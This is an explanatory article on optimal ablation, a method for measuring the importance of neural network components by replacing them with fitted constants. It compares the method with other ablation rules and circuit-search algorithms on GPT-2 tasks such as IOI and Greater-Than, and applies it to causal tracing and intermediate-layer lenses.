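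One way to guarantee a neutral value is to train the network with dropout, so that it learns to treat a zero as a sign that a component has stopped working. Zero ablation should then measure deletion accurately. Li and Janson reject this solution because retraining changes the network under study. Dropout also encourages the network to spread a computation over several components so that losing any one of them does little damage, which would make the measurements less useful for finding out which component does what.

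### When the mean is already optimal

If the network doubled the component's value instead of squaring it, the full model would output 0 or 8. The mean, 2, leads to an output of 4, and no other constant has a lower average loss. This follows from a general result. Let the output be c·A(x) + b(x), where c is a fixed number and b(x) is the contribution of the rest of the network. Replacing A(x) with a changes the output by c·(a − A(x)), because b(x) cancels. The average squared error is then

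c² · ( variance of A + (a − mean of A)² ),

which is lowest when a is the mean. Li and Janson state the result for vectors and let c vary from prompt to prompt, as long as it is independent of A(x).

If c does depend on A(x), the mean is no longer optimal even though the later computation is linear. Suppose the network multiplies the component's output by 3 on the prompts where it is 4, and by 1 on the prompts where it is 0. Errors on the first group then count nine times as much, and the best constant is 3.6 instead of 2. Something similar could happen in a transformer, because how strongly a later head attends to a position often depends on what earlier components wrote there.

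Mean ablation is thus a special case of optimal ablation, and it approximates optimal ablation well when the later computation is roughly linear. Li and Janson consider most networks too nonlinear for this approximation and say the mean can then be an arbitrarily bad choice. The result also assumes squared error, so it wouldn't hold exactly for KL divergence even if the path to the logits were perfectly linear.

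Li and Janson also sketch an extension that uses several constants and gives each prompt the one that suits it best. In the squaring example, the constants 0 and 4 would reduce the loss to zero. This is not a total ablation, because the choice of constant depends on the prompt, and it serves a different purpose. If a few constants suffice, the component only sorts the prompts into a few classes.

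### From the lowest loss to the lost information

Li and Janson's case for the method depends on the claim that the lowest Δ is the best available measure of deletion. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Removing a component means making its value independent of the prompt.
2. All total ablations remove the same information, so if one of them has a higher Δ than another, missing information can't explain the difference.
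3. The total ablation with the lowest Δ therefore has the least spoofing and comes closest to measuring deletion alone.

The first premise defines "removal" in a clear and testable way, but other definitions are possible. A replacement can be independent of the prompt and still keep whatever the component contributes on every prompt, which zero ablation also removes. Miller and colleagues would treat these two kinds of removal as different questions about the circuit. A fitted constant may even carry more information about the task than the component's average does.

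A third meaning comes from work on the inputs of image classifiers. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) also train a baseline value to stand for a missing input, such as a pixel. They describe a network's output as a sum of effects that occur only when certain inputs are present together, for example a bird's forehead, eyes and beak. A good baseline for an input should remove every effect that depends on it without creating new ones, as blacked-out patches might if they formed a line that the network responds to. On CIFAR-10 images, the trained baselines scored 0.12 on a measure that counts both surviving and newly created effects, compared with 0.66 for zeros and 0.80 for means.

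One of Ren and colleagues' examples shows how their baseline differs from Li and Janson's optimal constant. A function multiplies (p − 2) by (q − 3). Ren and colleagues set the baseline for p to 2, because the product is then zero whatever q is. For Li and Janson, the optimal constant is the mean of p if p and q are independent and the loss is the squared error, because the function is linear in p for any fixed q. If that mean is 3, the first factor is 1, so the interaction continues with the best uninformed guess of p. Li and Janson's constant seems better suited to measuring lost information, and Ren and colleagues' baseline to finding out what the interaction contributes.

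The second premise is correct, since a value that is independent of the prompt can't contain information about it, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Li and Janson attribute the entire difference between another method's Δ and the optimal one to spoofing, which is right only if the optimal constant does nothing except avoid harm. Two ablations can also differ in Δ because one of them helps the model in a way the intact component did not.

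In the squaring example, no constant can push the loss below 64, because nothing else in the network carries information about the component's value. But in a transformer, the other components still have access to the whole prompt. A constant might lead some of them to supply the missing information by a route the model doesn't normally use, much as disabling one module activated its substitute in Redwood Research's dropout example. Δ would then understate the harm that deletion does to the model's usual computation. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely for complex tasks.

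The lowest Δ can therefore overestimate the performance lost by deleting a component, if no available value makes the model's predictions reflect the uncertainty left by the missing information, or underestimate it, if the constant itself improves performance. Where that improvement is small, the lowest Δ is still the best estimate among total ablations.

Li and Janson support their reading by comparing optimal ablation with counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation deletes less information, because a matched prompt shares some information with the current one. Yet the circuits they tested had a higher loss under counterfactual ablation. Lost information can't explain this difference, so they infer that most of the loss comes from spoofing. The inference is reasonable, but it too requires assuming that the fitted constants aren't helping.

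Li and Janson don't present the argument as conclusive. In their discussion of limitations, they say they have no entirely precise definition of a component's importance, and that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of it is the correct one. They therefore also rely on how useful the method is in applications.

### What the model could do and what it does

Another difficulty is that "could have achieved" refers to the model's potential, while researchers usually propose a circuit to explain what the model actually does. A low Δ under resampling means that the circuit works with the values that the rest of the network normally produces. A low Δ under optimal ablation supports only the weaker claim that the circuit works with at least one set of constants.

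The same applies to single components. According to Li and Janson, a Δ near zero validates the hypothesis that a component provides no relevant information for the task, since the model performs almost as well with a constant as with the component's real value. But this only shows that the model can perform the task without that information if it receives a suitable constant, and the intact model may still be using the information.

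Every ablation creates conditions that don't normally occur in the model, so this difficulty isn't unique to optimal ablation. The method also limits what the constants can do, because they are the same for every prompt. If the ablated model outputs "Mary" for one sentence and "Paul" for another, the difference must have come through the circuit. The constants can still change how the circuit's components respond to the information they receive.

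As a result, a large gap is more informative than a small one. If the best constants leave a large gap, no other total ablation of the same components will close it. Either the circuit lacks something the model needs, or no constants for the excluded components work acceptably across inputs. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the constants may have produced it by changing how the network does the task.

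### Earlier learned constants

Before Li and Janson, engineers trained similar replacement values when pruning networks, which means removing parts to make them smaller and faster. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which standardize each channel (the output of one learned filter), multiply it by a trained scale γ and add a trained shift β. In *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming* (2017), training pushes the scales towards zero, and channels with small scales are candidates for pruning.

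*Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018) explains how to remove a channel whose scale is exactly zero. The channel outputs the same number, determined by β, for every image, so its contribution to the next layer can be added to that layer's fixed offset. Ye and colleagues calculate the new offset and then fine-tune the smaller network, because the substitution is only approximate at the edges of an image.

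For a single channel, this kind of pruning is almost the same as optimal ablation, since training chooses a constant that keeps the loss low. But the same training also changes the network's weights, and fine-tuning changes them again. This makes sense for producing a small network that works well, but it reveals little about the original network, because testing that network requires keeping its other parts fixed. Optimal ablation also works on single edges, whereas this kind of pruning removes whole channels.

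Masking methods are closer in purpose, because they explain a trained network without changing its weights. A method by De Cao and colleagues finds words that a language model can do without and replaces them with a learned vector. Li and Janson point out that it learns a different vector for each text. The vector can therefore contain information about the words it replaces, so replacing them with it is not a total ablation.

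A follow-up method, GraphMask, comes nearer still. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, apply it to graph neural networks, in which nodes send messages to their neighbours. Simply deleting messages can destabilize such a network if it has learned to expect many of them, even when their content is irrelevant. GraphMask therefore replaces each unneeded message with a learned vector b, which is the same for all inputs and all edges in a layer:

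new message = z · message + (1 − z) · b.

The gate z is 1 to keep a message and 0 to replace it with the constant vector b. A small additional network sets the gate after reading the states of both nodes and the message itself, so the presence of b can leak information about the message. For example, if messages are either "yes" or "no" and the gate masks every "no", the receiving node gets either "yes" or b, and b carries the same information as "no". In optimal ablation, the list of excluded edges is the same for every prompt, so the presence of a constant gives no information about the message it replaced. Li and Janson also object that the gating network adds computation that the original model didn't have.

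Schlichtkrull and colleagues used a trained network to set the gates in order to avoid a problem they call hindsight bias. This bias can arise when a separate search is run on each input for the smallest set of edges that preserves the prediction, because the search can use the outcome to choose the edges. They demonstrated it on a model that judges whether a graph has more edges of one colour than of another. The model has to compare the two counts, so a faithful explanation must include every edge of both colours. The separate searches typically kept a single edge of the winning colour, which was enough to produce the right answer, and found only 16.7% of the relevant edges. GraphMask, which learns one masking rule from many graphs and applies it without access to the outcome, found all of them, and 98.8% of the edges it kept were relevant.

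Hindsight bias is the gap between what a model could do and what it does, and the experiment suggests that sharing one rule across many inputs reduces it. Optimal ablation is partly protected from this bias because it uses one circuit and one set of constants for every prompt in the task. But the prompts in a task such as IOI are all alike, and the fitting procedure uses the model's predictions on them, so it could still find a shortcut that works for the whole task, though not one that works only for a single sentence.

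## How the constants are fitted

The scope for such a shortcut through the constants depends on how many numbers the procedure fits and what else it selects at the same time.

### Fitting constants to a given circuit

Li and Janson look for the best constants with stochastic gradient descent. This method measures the loss on a small random batch of prompts, calculates how a slight change in each constant would affect it, moves the constants in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with a new batch. If the circuit is already settled, the procedure is as follows:

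1. Run the full model on many prompts from the task and average each component's output. These means are the starting constants. Li and Janson average over 20,000 prompts in their tests of single components.
2. Draw a batch of prompts and record the full model's predictions on them.
3. Run the same prompts again, with the real signal on the circuit's edges and the constants on all the others.
4. Calculate Δ on this batch, and its gradient with respect to the constants. The model's weights stay frozen.
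5. Adjust the constants and return to step 2. Li and Janson use a learning rate of 0.002 and stop after 10,000 batches.

Gradient descent only approximates the best constants, so a poor fit can make the circuit look worse than it would under exact optimal ablation, but not better if the final measurement uses enough new prompts.

Li and Janson put the same padding token in front of every prompt and never replace a component's output at that position. Tokens in GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens, so the prompt can't affect the output there, and the output contains no information about the prompt to remove. Heads may also attend to this position when no other token gives a strong signal, so Li and Janson treat it as part of the architecture.

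At each position, an attention head in GPT-2 small produces a vector of 64 numbers, which a fixed matrix turns into the 768 numbers that the head adds to the residual stream. The head can therefore write to only a 64-dimensional part of the stream. A constant with 768 free numbers could push the stream in directions that the head never can, so Li and Janson fit the 64 numbers that come before the matrix. An MLP block has no such restriction, and its constant has 768 numbers.

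### One constant per component, position or edge

With one constant per component, the 144 heads need 144 × 64 = 9,216 numbers and the 12 MLP blocks need 12 × 768 = 9,216, for a total of 18,432. The input node adds another 768 if the circuit leaves out any of its edges.

For circuits, Li and Janson fit one constant per component and share it across token positions. They start each constant at the component's mean over positions after the ninth, because the earliest positions can have unusual effects. When they ablate a single component, they instead fit a separate constant for each position, pooling the later positions as they do for the mean. Doing this for every component would take 276,480 numbers for a prompt of 15 tokens.

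Li and Janson deliberately share one constant across positions, even though this puts optimal ablation at a disadvantage. They want to show that the method can do well without position-specific values, since they expect interpretability research to move from templated prompts to ordinary text, where the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a comma in the next. A constant for the fifth position would then have little meaning.

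A separate constant for each edge would take far more numbers. In GPT-2 small, 29,592 edges start at a head and would need 64 numbers each, while 2,899 start at an MLP block or the input and would need 768 each, for a total of about 4.1 million. Li and Janson concede that this version would be consistent with the idea of optimal ablation, because none of the constants would carry information about the prompt. They reject it because it has many more parameters and might increase the model's computational capacity. In the original model, a component sends the same output to every component that uses it, whereas edge constants could send them conflicting values. Using a single constant per component also makes ablating all of a component's outgoing edges the same as ablating the component.

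The figure of 4.1 million overstates the extra freedom, because the constants that arrive at an input are added together. The network has 445 inputs: three for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the output. Edge constants therefore amount to at most one free offset of 768 numbers per input, or 341,760 numbers in total. That is still about 18 times as many as one constant per component requires, and fitting them resembles training a new set of bias terms throughout the network, so the concern about capacity seems justified.

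### Why the constants depend on the circuit

The best constant for a component depends on which of its edges the circuit leaves out. Take the earlier component that outputs 0 on half of the prompts and 4 on the other half, and suppose two later components read it. One passes the value on unchanged and the other squares it. The loss is the sum of the squared errors in their outputs.

If the circuit excludes only the edge to the first reader, the best constant is the mean, 2. If it excludes only the edge to the second, the best constant is √8, or about 2.83. If it excludes both, both readers receive the same constant, and the best value is about 2.80. The best constant can also change when the circuit gains or loses another component that feeds the same readers.

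This creates a problem for the usual search methods, which need the replacement values in advance. ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole graph and tries removing one edge at a time, leaving the edge out if Δ rises by less than a set threshold. Each trial takes only a quick measurement with mean ablation, but optimal ablation requires fitting new constants each time, because every candidate circuit has its own best values. Fitting them for 10,000 batches at each of the 32,491 edges would take about 325 million batches.

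Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids separate trials. It estimates the effect of replacing each edge by multiplying the change in the signal by the slope of the loss, and keeps the edges with the largest estimates. These estimates can be rough. On the Docstring task, they correlated only modestly with the effects of actual replacements (R² of about 0.27), according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. EAP still recovered circuits better than ACDC, because ranking the edges correctly matters more than estimating the size of their effects accurately. But EAP needs a replacement value to calculate the change in the signal, and the right value depends on the circuit, which hasn't been found yet.

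Li and Janson therefore run ACDC and EAP with counterfactual ablation, then fit constants to the finished circuits. This puts both methods at a disadvantage in any comparison under optimal ablation, because they select edges using a different kind of replacement value.

### Searching with partly replaced edges

To choose the edges and the constants together, the search has to make the choice of edges gradual. Each edge gets a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1, which works like the gate in GraphMask, and the receiving component gets

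α · A(x) + (1 − α) · a.

Gradient descent can now adjust the coefficients, but it often leaves them at intermediate values. It finds the best strength for each edge, but the researcher wants to know whether to keep the edge.

A pruning method by Louizos and colleagues deals with this by drawing each coefficient at random and adjusting the distribution it comes from. The distribution, HardConcrete, covers the range from 0 to 1 but often produces exactly 0 or 1. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) adapts the method to the edges of a transformer and applies it to models as large as CodeLlama-13B, about 100 times the size that automated circuit searches usually handle. Li and Janson also tried HardConcrete sampling on edges, but after 10,000 batches it still had not settled whether to keep or remove many of them.

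Their own algorithm, Uniform Gradient Sampling, gives each edge a probability θ of belonging to the circuit. On every run it draws a coefficient for each edge as follows, where w = θ(1 − θ):

| Coefficient α | Probability | At the start of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 (keep the edge) | θ − w/2 | 63% |
| Exactly 0 (replace it) | 1 − θ − w/2 | 17% |
| Random number between 0 and 1 | w | 20% |

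All edges start with the same θ, about 0.73, because random starting values led to worse circuits. As θ approaches 0 or 1, w shrinks, so most intermediate draws are for undecided edges, and settled edges cause less interference.

The algorithm uses the intermediate draws to update θ. For each edge, it has to estimate how much the loss would change if the edge carried its real signal instead of the constant. Testing every edge separately would be too slow. Li and Janson also considered sampling whole circuits at random and comparing those that contained an edge with those that didn't, but differences in the other edges obscured that edge's effect.

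They instead estimate the effect of keeping the edge by taking the slope of the loss with respect to α at a uniformly random α between 0 and 1. This estimate is unbiased because the average slope over that range equals the loss at α = 1 minus the loss at α = 0.

For example, suppose that a component outputs 4, the constant is 0 and the network squares the value it receives. The full model outputs 16 and the partly ablated model outputs (4α)², so the loss is (16α² − 16)². It falls from 256 at α = 0 to zero at α = 1. The slope is 1024 · α · (α² − 1), and its average over the interval is −256, which equals the change in the loss. But the slope is zero at α = 1, where the model is intact, so a method that measured it only there would estimate that the edge has no effect. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, includes EAP-IG, a variant of EAP that reduces this problem in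 a similar way by combining slopes at several points between the original and the replacement signal.

A single backward pass through the network gives the slope for every edge at once. The calculus result is exact only if one edge at a time has an intermediate coefficient, whereas Uniform Gradient Sampling mixes many edges in the same run. It relies on the assumption that they don't distort one another's slopes much. For each edge, the update follows

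gradient for θ = sparsity penalty + average slope over the runs where 0 < α < 1.

θ rises if keeping the edge lowers the loss by more than the penalty, and falls otherwise. Li and Janson typically use batches of 60 runs, with 12 different draws of the coefficients for each of five prompts.

The penalty controls the size of the circuit. Its main term adds a fixed amount λ for each edge, so a higher λ produces a smaller circuit. A second term increases the penalty on an edge if the components at its ends have few other edges in the circuit. With the usual setting, this adds at most λ/2 for each of the two components. The second term favours circuits that pass through few components, even if those components are densely connected. Li and Janson expect researchers to eventually combine many circuits into an account of a whole model, and they think circuits with fewer components would interact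 in simpler ways.

Gradient descent also adjusts the constants during the same runs, but only through edges with α = 0. An intermediate coefficient would pull a constant towards the value that works best in a mixture, which is the wrong value for an edge that the final circuit excludes and so fully replaces. In the squaring example with outputs 0 and 4, the best constant is 2.83 for full replacement, but about 3.6 if the next component receives half the real signal and half the constant.

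On each run, the algorithm also removes edges that lie on no path from the input to the output. At the end, it keeps every edge whose probability θ is above 0.5. The cut-off matters little, since nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 by then. A search takes one to two hours on a single Nvidia A100 GPU, about as long as ACDC. The algorithm also works with the other ablation rules if the replacement values follow the rule and the algorithm doesn't update them.

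Li and Janson then discard the constants fitted during the search. For each finished circuit, including those from ACDC and EAP, they fit new constants for 10,000 batches, starting from the task means. This gives every circuit the same amount of fitting before they calculate its final score.

### Three procedures with the same name

Researchers have used the name "optimal ablation" for procedures that fit the constants at different stages. The differences affect what a score means.

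Li and Janson's search fits the constants and selects the circuit at the same time. The result shows that a circuit of a certain size can reach a certain Δ with some set of constants. Because the search is approximate, a smaller or better circuit may exist. The search also favors dropping any edge that a constant can replace without much loss, even if the intact model uses the signal on that edge. It therefore selects circuits that work well with fitted constants, and their scores may not carry over to other replacement values. The refit corrects a narrower problem. The search fits its constants to many different sampled circuits, so they may not be the best ones for the final circuit.

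Zhang and colleagues fit constants only after the circuit is fixed. They take circuits that researchers found by hand or with ACDC, EAP-IG or Edge Pruning, and fit all the constants for each circuit jointly. Like Li and Janson, they use one constant per component, and for heads the constant replaces the output before the final matrix is applied. For IOI they fit on 13,000 prompts in batches of 16, with a single template and prompt length in each batch. After every pass through the data, they measure the KL divergence on 10,000 validation prompts. They stop when it hasn't improved for three passes in a row, and keep the constants that gave the lowest value. The IOI fits took up to 10,725 updates, close to the 10,000 batches in Li and Janson's refit.

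This procedure comes closest to the definition of optimal ablation for a given circuit. The constants had no influence on which edges the circuit contains, so a good score can't result from choosing edges that suit them. Testing on a third set of prompts also prevents constants that overfit the training prompts from inflating the score. The result is still only an upper bound on the lowest possible Δ for that circuit, and it doesn't show whether a different circuit would do better.

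In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues fit a constant for each component on its own, while the rest of the model runs normally. Each fit lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the validation loss stops improving. They then use these constants as replacement values when searching for circuits. Because the values do not depend on the circuit, a method like EAP can use them as easily as it uses means.

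This procedure approximates the optimal constant for a single component. But when a circuit excludes many components, optimal ablation is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as mean ablation. Suppose that components A and B always have the same output, 0 on half of the prompts and 4 on the other half, and that the network multiplies them. The full model outputs 0 or 16. If only one component is ablated, setting it to 4 gives the right answer on every prompt, because the other still distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. But if both are set to 4, the network outputs 16 on every prompt, and the average squared error is 128. Setting both to their mean, 2, gives an error of 80, and constants fitted jointly, such as √8 for each, give 64.

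Each constant in this example is perfect only because the other component is still working. Transformers often contain components that do overlapping work, so constants fitted one at a time may be poor choices when a circuit excludes most of the network.

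## Optimal ablation compared with other methods on GPT-2

Li and Janson first compared six ablation rules on single components, where it is correct to fit each component's constant separately. They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on IOI prompts and measured Δ under each rule.

### Single components

| Rule | Average Δ | Optimal Δ as a share of this rule's Δ (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
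|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The third column gives the median, across the 156 components, of a component's Δ under optimal ablation divided by its Δ under the other rule. The rank correlation measures how similarly two rules order the components by importance, and a value of 1 means the order is the same.

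The low average for optimal ablation is expected. It has a separate constant for each token position here, so the guarantee covers every other rule in the table except counterfactual ablation, apart from imperfect fitting and small differences in how the rules treat the ends of long prompts. But the theory doesn't determine how large the difference should be. If the later computation were close to linear, the mean would probably be close to the best constant. Yet for the median component, Δ with the best constant is only a third of Δ with the mean.

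The average Δ for counterfactual ablation is more than eight times the optimal one, but for the median component the optimal Δ is 88.9% of the counterfactual Δ. Both figures can be true because a few components with a very large Δ can dominate an average without affecting the median. For example, suppose that nine out of ten components have a Δ of 0.0010 under counterfactual ablation and 0.0009 under optimal ablation, while the tenth has 0.30 and 0.03. The median ratio is 90%, but the averages are about 0.031 and 0.004, which differ by a factor of eight.

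Something similar must be true of GPT-2 small. For half of the components, the optimal Δ is at least 88.9% of the counterfactual one. Since the optimal values are so small in total, at least 86% of the counterfactual total must come from the other half. The first MLP block is a likely contributor, because Wang and colleagues found that it was the only MLP block whose removal on its own seriously harmed performance on IOI. So the two rules give similar values for the many components that matter little, but differ on how much removing an important one harms performance. Spoofing could explain this, since an important component that receives the wrong names can do more damage than an unimportant one. Another possible explanation is that the optimal constants help the model more when there is more damage to repair.

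The rank correlation is better evidence for optimal ablation than the low average, because minimizing Δ guarantees nothing about the order of the components. Optimal ablation uses no matched prompts, yet it ranks components more like counterfactual ablation does than the counterfactual mean, which uses them. The correlation between the logarithms of the Δ values is also highest for optimal ablation (0.908, compared with at most 0.847 for the others). The strength of this evidence depends on how good a standard counterfactual ablation is. Li and Janson think that spoofing inflates its results, so perfect agreement with it wouldn't be ideal.

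Later work has also found that the replacement value affects such rankings. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for heads that take over when others are ablated, tested a ranking of GPT-2 small's heads made by ablating them one at a time on IOI. The ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means.

### Circuits of the same size

Li and Janson also compared optimal ablation with mean, resample and counterfactual ablation on whole circuits for the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. They searched for circuits separately under each method and scored the resulting circuits under the same method. The results therefore compare the best circuits they found for each method, and don't show how a single circuit scores under all four.

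On IOI, with 1,000 edges (about 3% of the graph), the best circuit under optimal ablation had a divergence from the full model (Δ) 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The differences were even larger for smaller circuits. On Greater-Than, optimal ablation also had by far the lowest Δ.

The search algorithm, Uniform Gradient Sampling, can't explain these differences, because it was the same for all four rules. It also did better than the older algorithms under every rule. With counterfactual ablation on IOI, for example, it found a circuit of 385 edges with a Δ of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar Δ had about twice as many edges.

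Because optimal ablation chooses its constants by minimization, it would be guaranteed to do at least as well as mean ablation if both methods could vary their values by position. But in the circuit experiments only the means can vary by position, which makes the 62% reduction somewhat more impressive. Minimization doesn't guarantee the lead over counterfactual ablation.

The lead over counterfactual ablation also seems to depend on how long the fitting lasts. As part of a check on random circuits, Li and Janson scored circuits of a few hundred edges after fitting the constants for only 200 batches instead of 10,000:

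| Rule | Δ on IOI | Δ on Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 1.779 | 0.056 |
| Mean | 0.264 | 0.033 |
| Counterfactual | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Optimal, after a short fit | 0.176 | 0.029 |

Here optimal ablation is only 8% better than counterfactual ablation on IOI, and it is worse on Greater-Than. This doesn't contradict the main results, because a short fit may stop well above the minimum. But it shows that counterfactual ablation, which uses matched prompts and needs no fitting, is competitive with optimal ablation on templated tasks.

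Resampling does far worse on IOI than on Greater-Than, and Li and Janson attribute this to the prompts. All Greater-Than prompts use the same template, so any two differ only in the noun and the years, whereas two IOI prompts may come from different templates and differ at almost every position. How much optimal ablation improves on resampling therefore depends heavily on how varied the prompts are.

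### The circuits that people found by hand

Li and Janson also scored two manual circuits, Wang and colleagues' for IOI and Hanna and colleagues' for Greater-Than. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit with the same number of edges had a Δ 29% lower than the manual circuit on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other three rules, the search found circuits that had fewer edges than the manual ones and a Δ 84% to 85% lower on IOI and 70% to 84% lower on Greater-Than. The manual IOI circuit's Δ is therefore about 1.4 times that of the circuit found by the search under optimal ablation, but more than six times under each of the other rules.

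Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits probably contain the important components, because researchers chose them after studying the mechanism closely. If these circuits score very poorly under an ablation method, it is probably because the ablated components are sending misleading signals. The circuits score close to the best for their size under optimal ablation, which Li and Janson take as a sign that it is the better measure.

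Fitting constants to minimize Δ doesn't guarantee this result. It lowers Δ for both the manual circuits and the circuits they are compared with, and the search can select edges that suit the constants, so the gap could easily have widened.

The weak point in the argument is that the manual circuits are not ground truth. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contained everything the model used, both should have lost about as much performance. This was roughly true when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart in logit difference, compared with a normal logit difference of 3.56. A simpler circuit, without the Negative Name Movers and some other heads,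 also came closer to the full model's average logit difference than their own did (0.1 away instead of 0.46).

Which heads are in the IOI circuit also depends on ablation. Three heads called Name Movers normally copy the answer to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers included the eight most influential of these backup heads in the 26-head circuit because of what they do when the Name Movers are ablated, although they don't normally move the answer to the output.

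Wang and colleagues also left the MLP blocks in place in all their experiments, even though the model can't do the task if all but the first are removed. Their circuit is a diagram of connections between classes of heads, and someone has to turn it into a list of edges before comparing it with search results. Conmy and colleagues did this by including an edge between every pair of heads that the diagram connects, and a manual circuit's score depends partly on choices like this.

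Miller and colleagues warn that comparing against a supposed ground-truth circuit can be misleading if researchers found that circuit using a different ablation. Here, that mismatch should count against optimal ablation. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by inserting values from three-name prompts, and Hanna and colleagues used prompts with a start year ending in "01" both to find their circuit and to test it. Li and Janson use the same kinds of matched prompts for counterfactual ablation. If circuits looked best under the ablation used to find them, the manual circuits should have come closest to the best under counterfactual ablation, but they did not.

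Hanna and colleagues' description of their test supports the spoofing explanation. If a component normally makes years after 1732 more likely, a signal from 1701 will make it promote all years after 1701, including the wrong ones up to 1732. They stress that the test is hard because most of the model receives input that should worsen its performance. Their circuit still kept most of the model's score, but that score only compares valid years with invalid ones.

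The difference between the two scores suggests another explanation, that the manual circuits might look better under optimal ablation partly because the constants make up for what the circuits lack. Hanna and colleagues never required their circuit to match the model's probability for each year. The full model gives the first valid year 6 percentage points more probability than the year just before the start year, while their circuit gives it 8 points more. Δ penalizes such deviations. Constants fitted to minimize Δ can correct the deviations that are similar on every prompt, but values from a matched prompt can't.

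If constants do this for most circuits, they would also reduce the differences between good and mediocre ones. This effect is limited, since random circuits still did much worse than the optimized ones. The search may also have been less thorough under optimal ablation, because it had to find edges and constants at the same time. In that case, the true best circuit would beat the manual one by more than 29% or 42%.

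A score close to the best also doesn't show that a circuit has the right parts. *CircuitKIT* compares the IOI circuits from six search methods with 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. One method filled 12 of its top 15 places with MLP blocks and included none of those heads, while ACDC found only two of them. The toolkit reports this overlap next to the faithfulness scores because two equally faithful circuits can contain different heads.

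The comparison with the manual circuits therefore moderately supports optimal ablation. A bias towards the methods that produced those circuits would not easily explain the result, but the comparison doesn't show whether the constants help or merely avoid harm.

### Finding where a model recalls facts

Li and Janson also used optimal ablation for two other purposes, which are partly independent tests of the method. One is causal tracing, a technique that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find the components that recall a fact. A model reads a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and answers "Paris". The researcher then corrupts the tokens that name the subject, which makes "Paris" less likely, and restores the original output of one component to see how much of the lost probability returns:

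recovered share = 1 − (probability still missing after restoration / probability lost to corruption).

If corruption lowers the probability of "Paris" from 30% to 10%, and restoring a component raises it to 14%, the recovered share is 1 − 16/20, or 20%.

Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject by adding random noise to its token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the network. Li and Janson instead replaced these embeddings with a fitted constant. They fitted the constants for GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. On the test prompts, the average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with constants.

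A few components stood out more clearly with constants than with noise. When Li and Janson restored five consecutive attention layers at the last token, the recovered share peaked at 42.6% with constants, for layers 30 to 34, and at 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average was 1.7% with constants and 7.0% with noise. Constants also gave clear results for single layers, with layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovering more than 8% on their own, whereas Meng and colleagues had restored several layers at once because the effects of single layers were so small.

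The higher peak is partly due to how Li and Janson fit the constant. They choose it to minimize the probability still missing after restoring the tested component, which favours whichever component they are testing. Testing on new prompts guards against overfitting but doesn't remove this advantage. The near-zero recovery for the middle layers is more convincing, because the fitting favoured those layers too.

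Meng and colleagues had identified the last token of the subject as especially important for recalling facts. With noise, restoring five MLP blocks at that token alone recovered 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at every subject token. With constants, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%, which suggests that the earlier subject tokens matter more than Meng and colleagues thought. Li and Janson caution that it is still unclear whether locating facts more precisely helps with practical tasks such as editing them.

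### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The other use is finding what a model would predict from the information it has gathered by a certain layer. A common tool for this, the tuned lens, uses a trained linear map to estimate the final state of the last token's residual stream from its state after that layer. Li and Janson's alternative, the Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens, runs the rest of the model but replaces the output of every later attention layer at the last token with a fitted constant. This stops the last token from receiving more information from earlier tokens, but the later MLP blocks still process what it already has.

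The OCA lens matched the model's final predictions better than the tuned lens did. In GPT-2-XL, its average divergence from them fell below 0.01 at around layer 35 of 48, while the tuned lens didn't reach that level even at the last layer. The guarantee for fitted constants doesn't extend to this comparison. The OCA lens also has far fewer parameters to fit, at most 76,800 in GPT-2-XL compared with more than 2.5 million for the tuned lens. But it can use the model's own MLP blocks, which can do much more than a linear map.

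Li and Janson then tested whether each lens uses the intermediate information in the same way as the model. They altered the residual stream at one layer and measured whether the alterations that changed the model's prediction most also changed the lens's prediction most, and whether the two predictions moved in the same direction. The OCA lens did better on both measures at every layer when they removed individual directions from the residual stream, and they found similar improvements with four other kinds of alteration.

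This is stronger evidence than the low prediction loss, because Li and Janson didn't fit the constants to do well on these measures. But the OCA lens also keeps the model's later MLP blocks, so it should respond to alterations more like the model than a linear map does. On these measures, Li and Janson compared the OCA lens only with the tuned lens. A version with means in place of the fitted constants would keep the same MLP blocks and might have done nearly as well.

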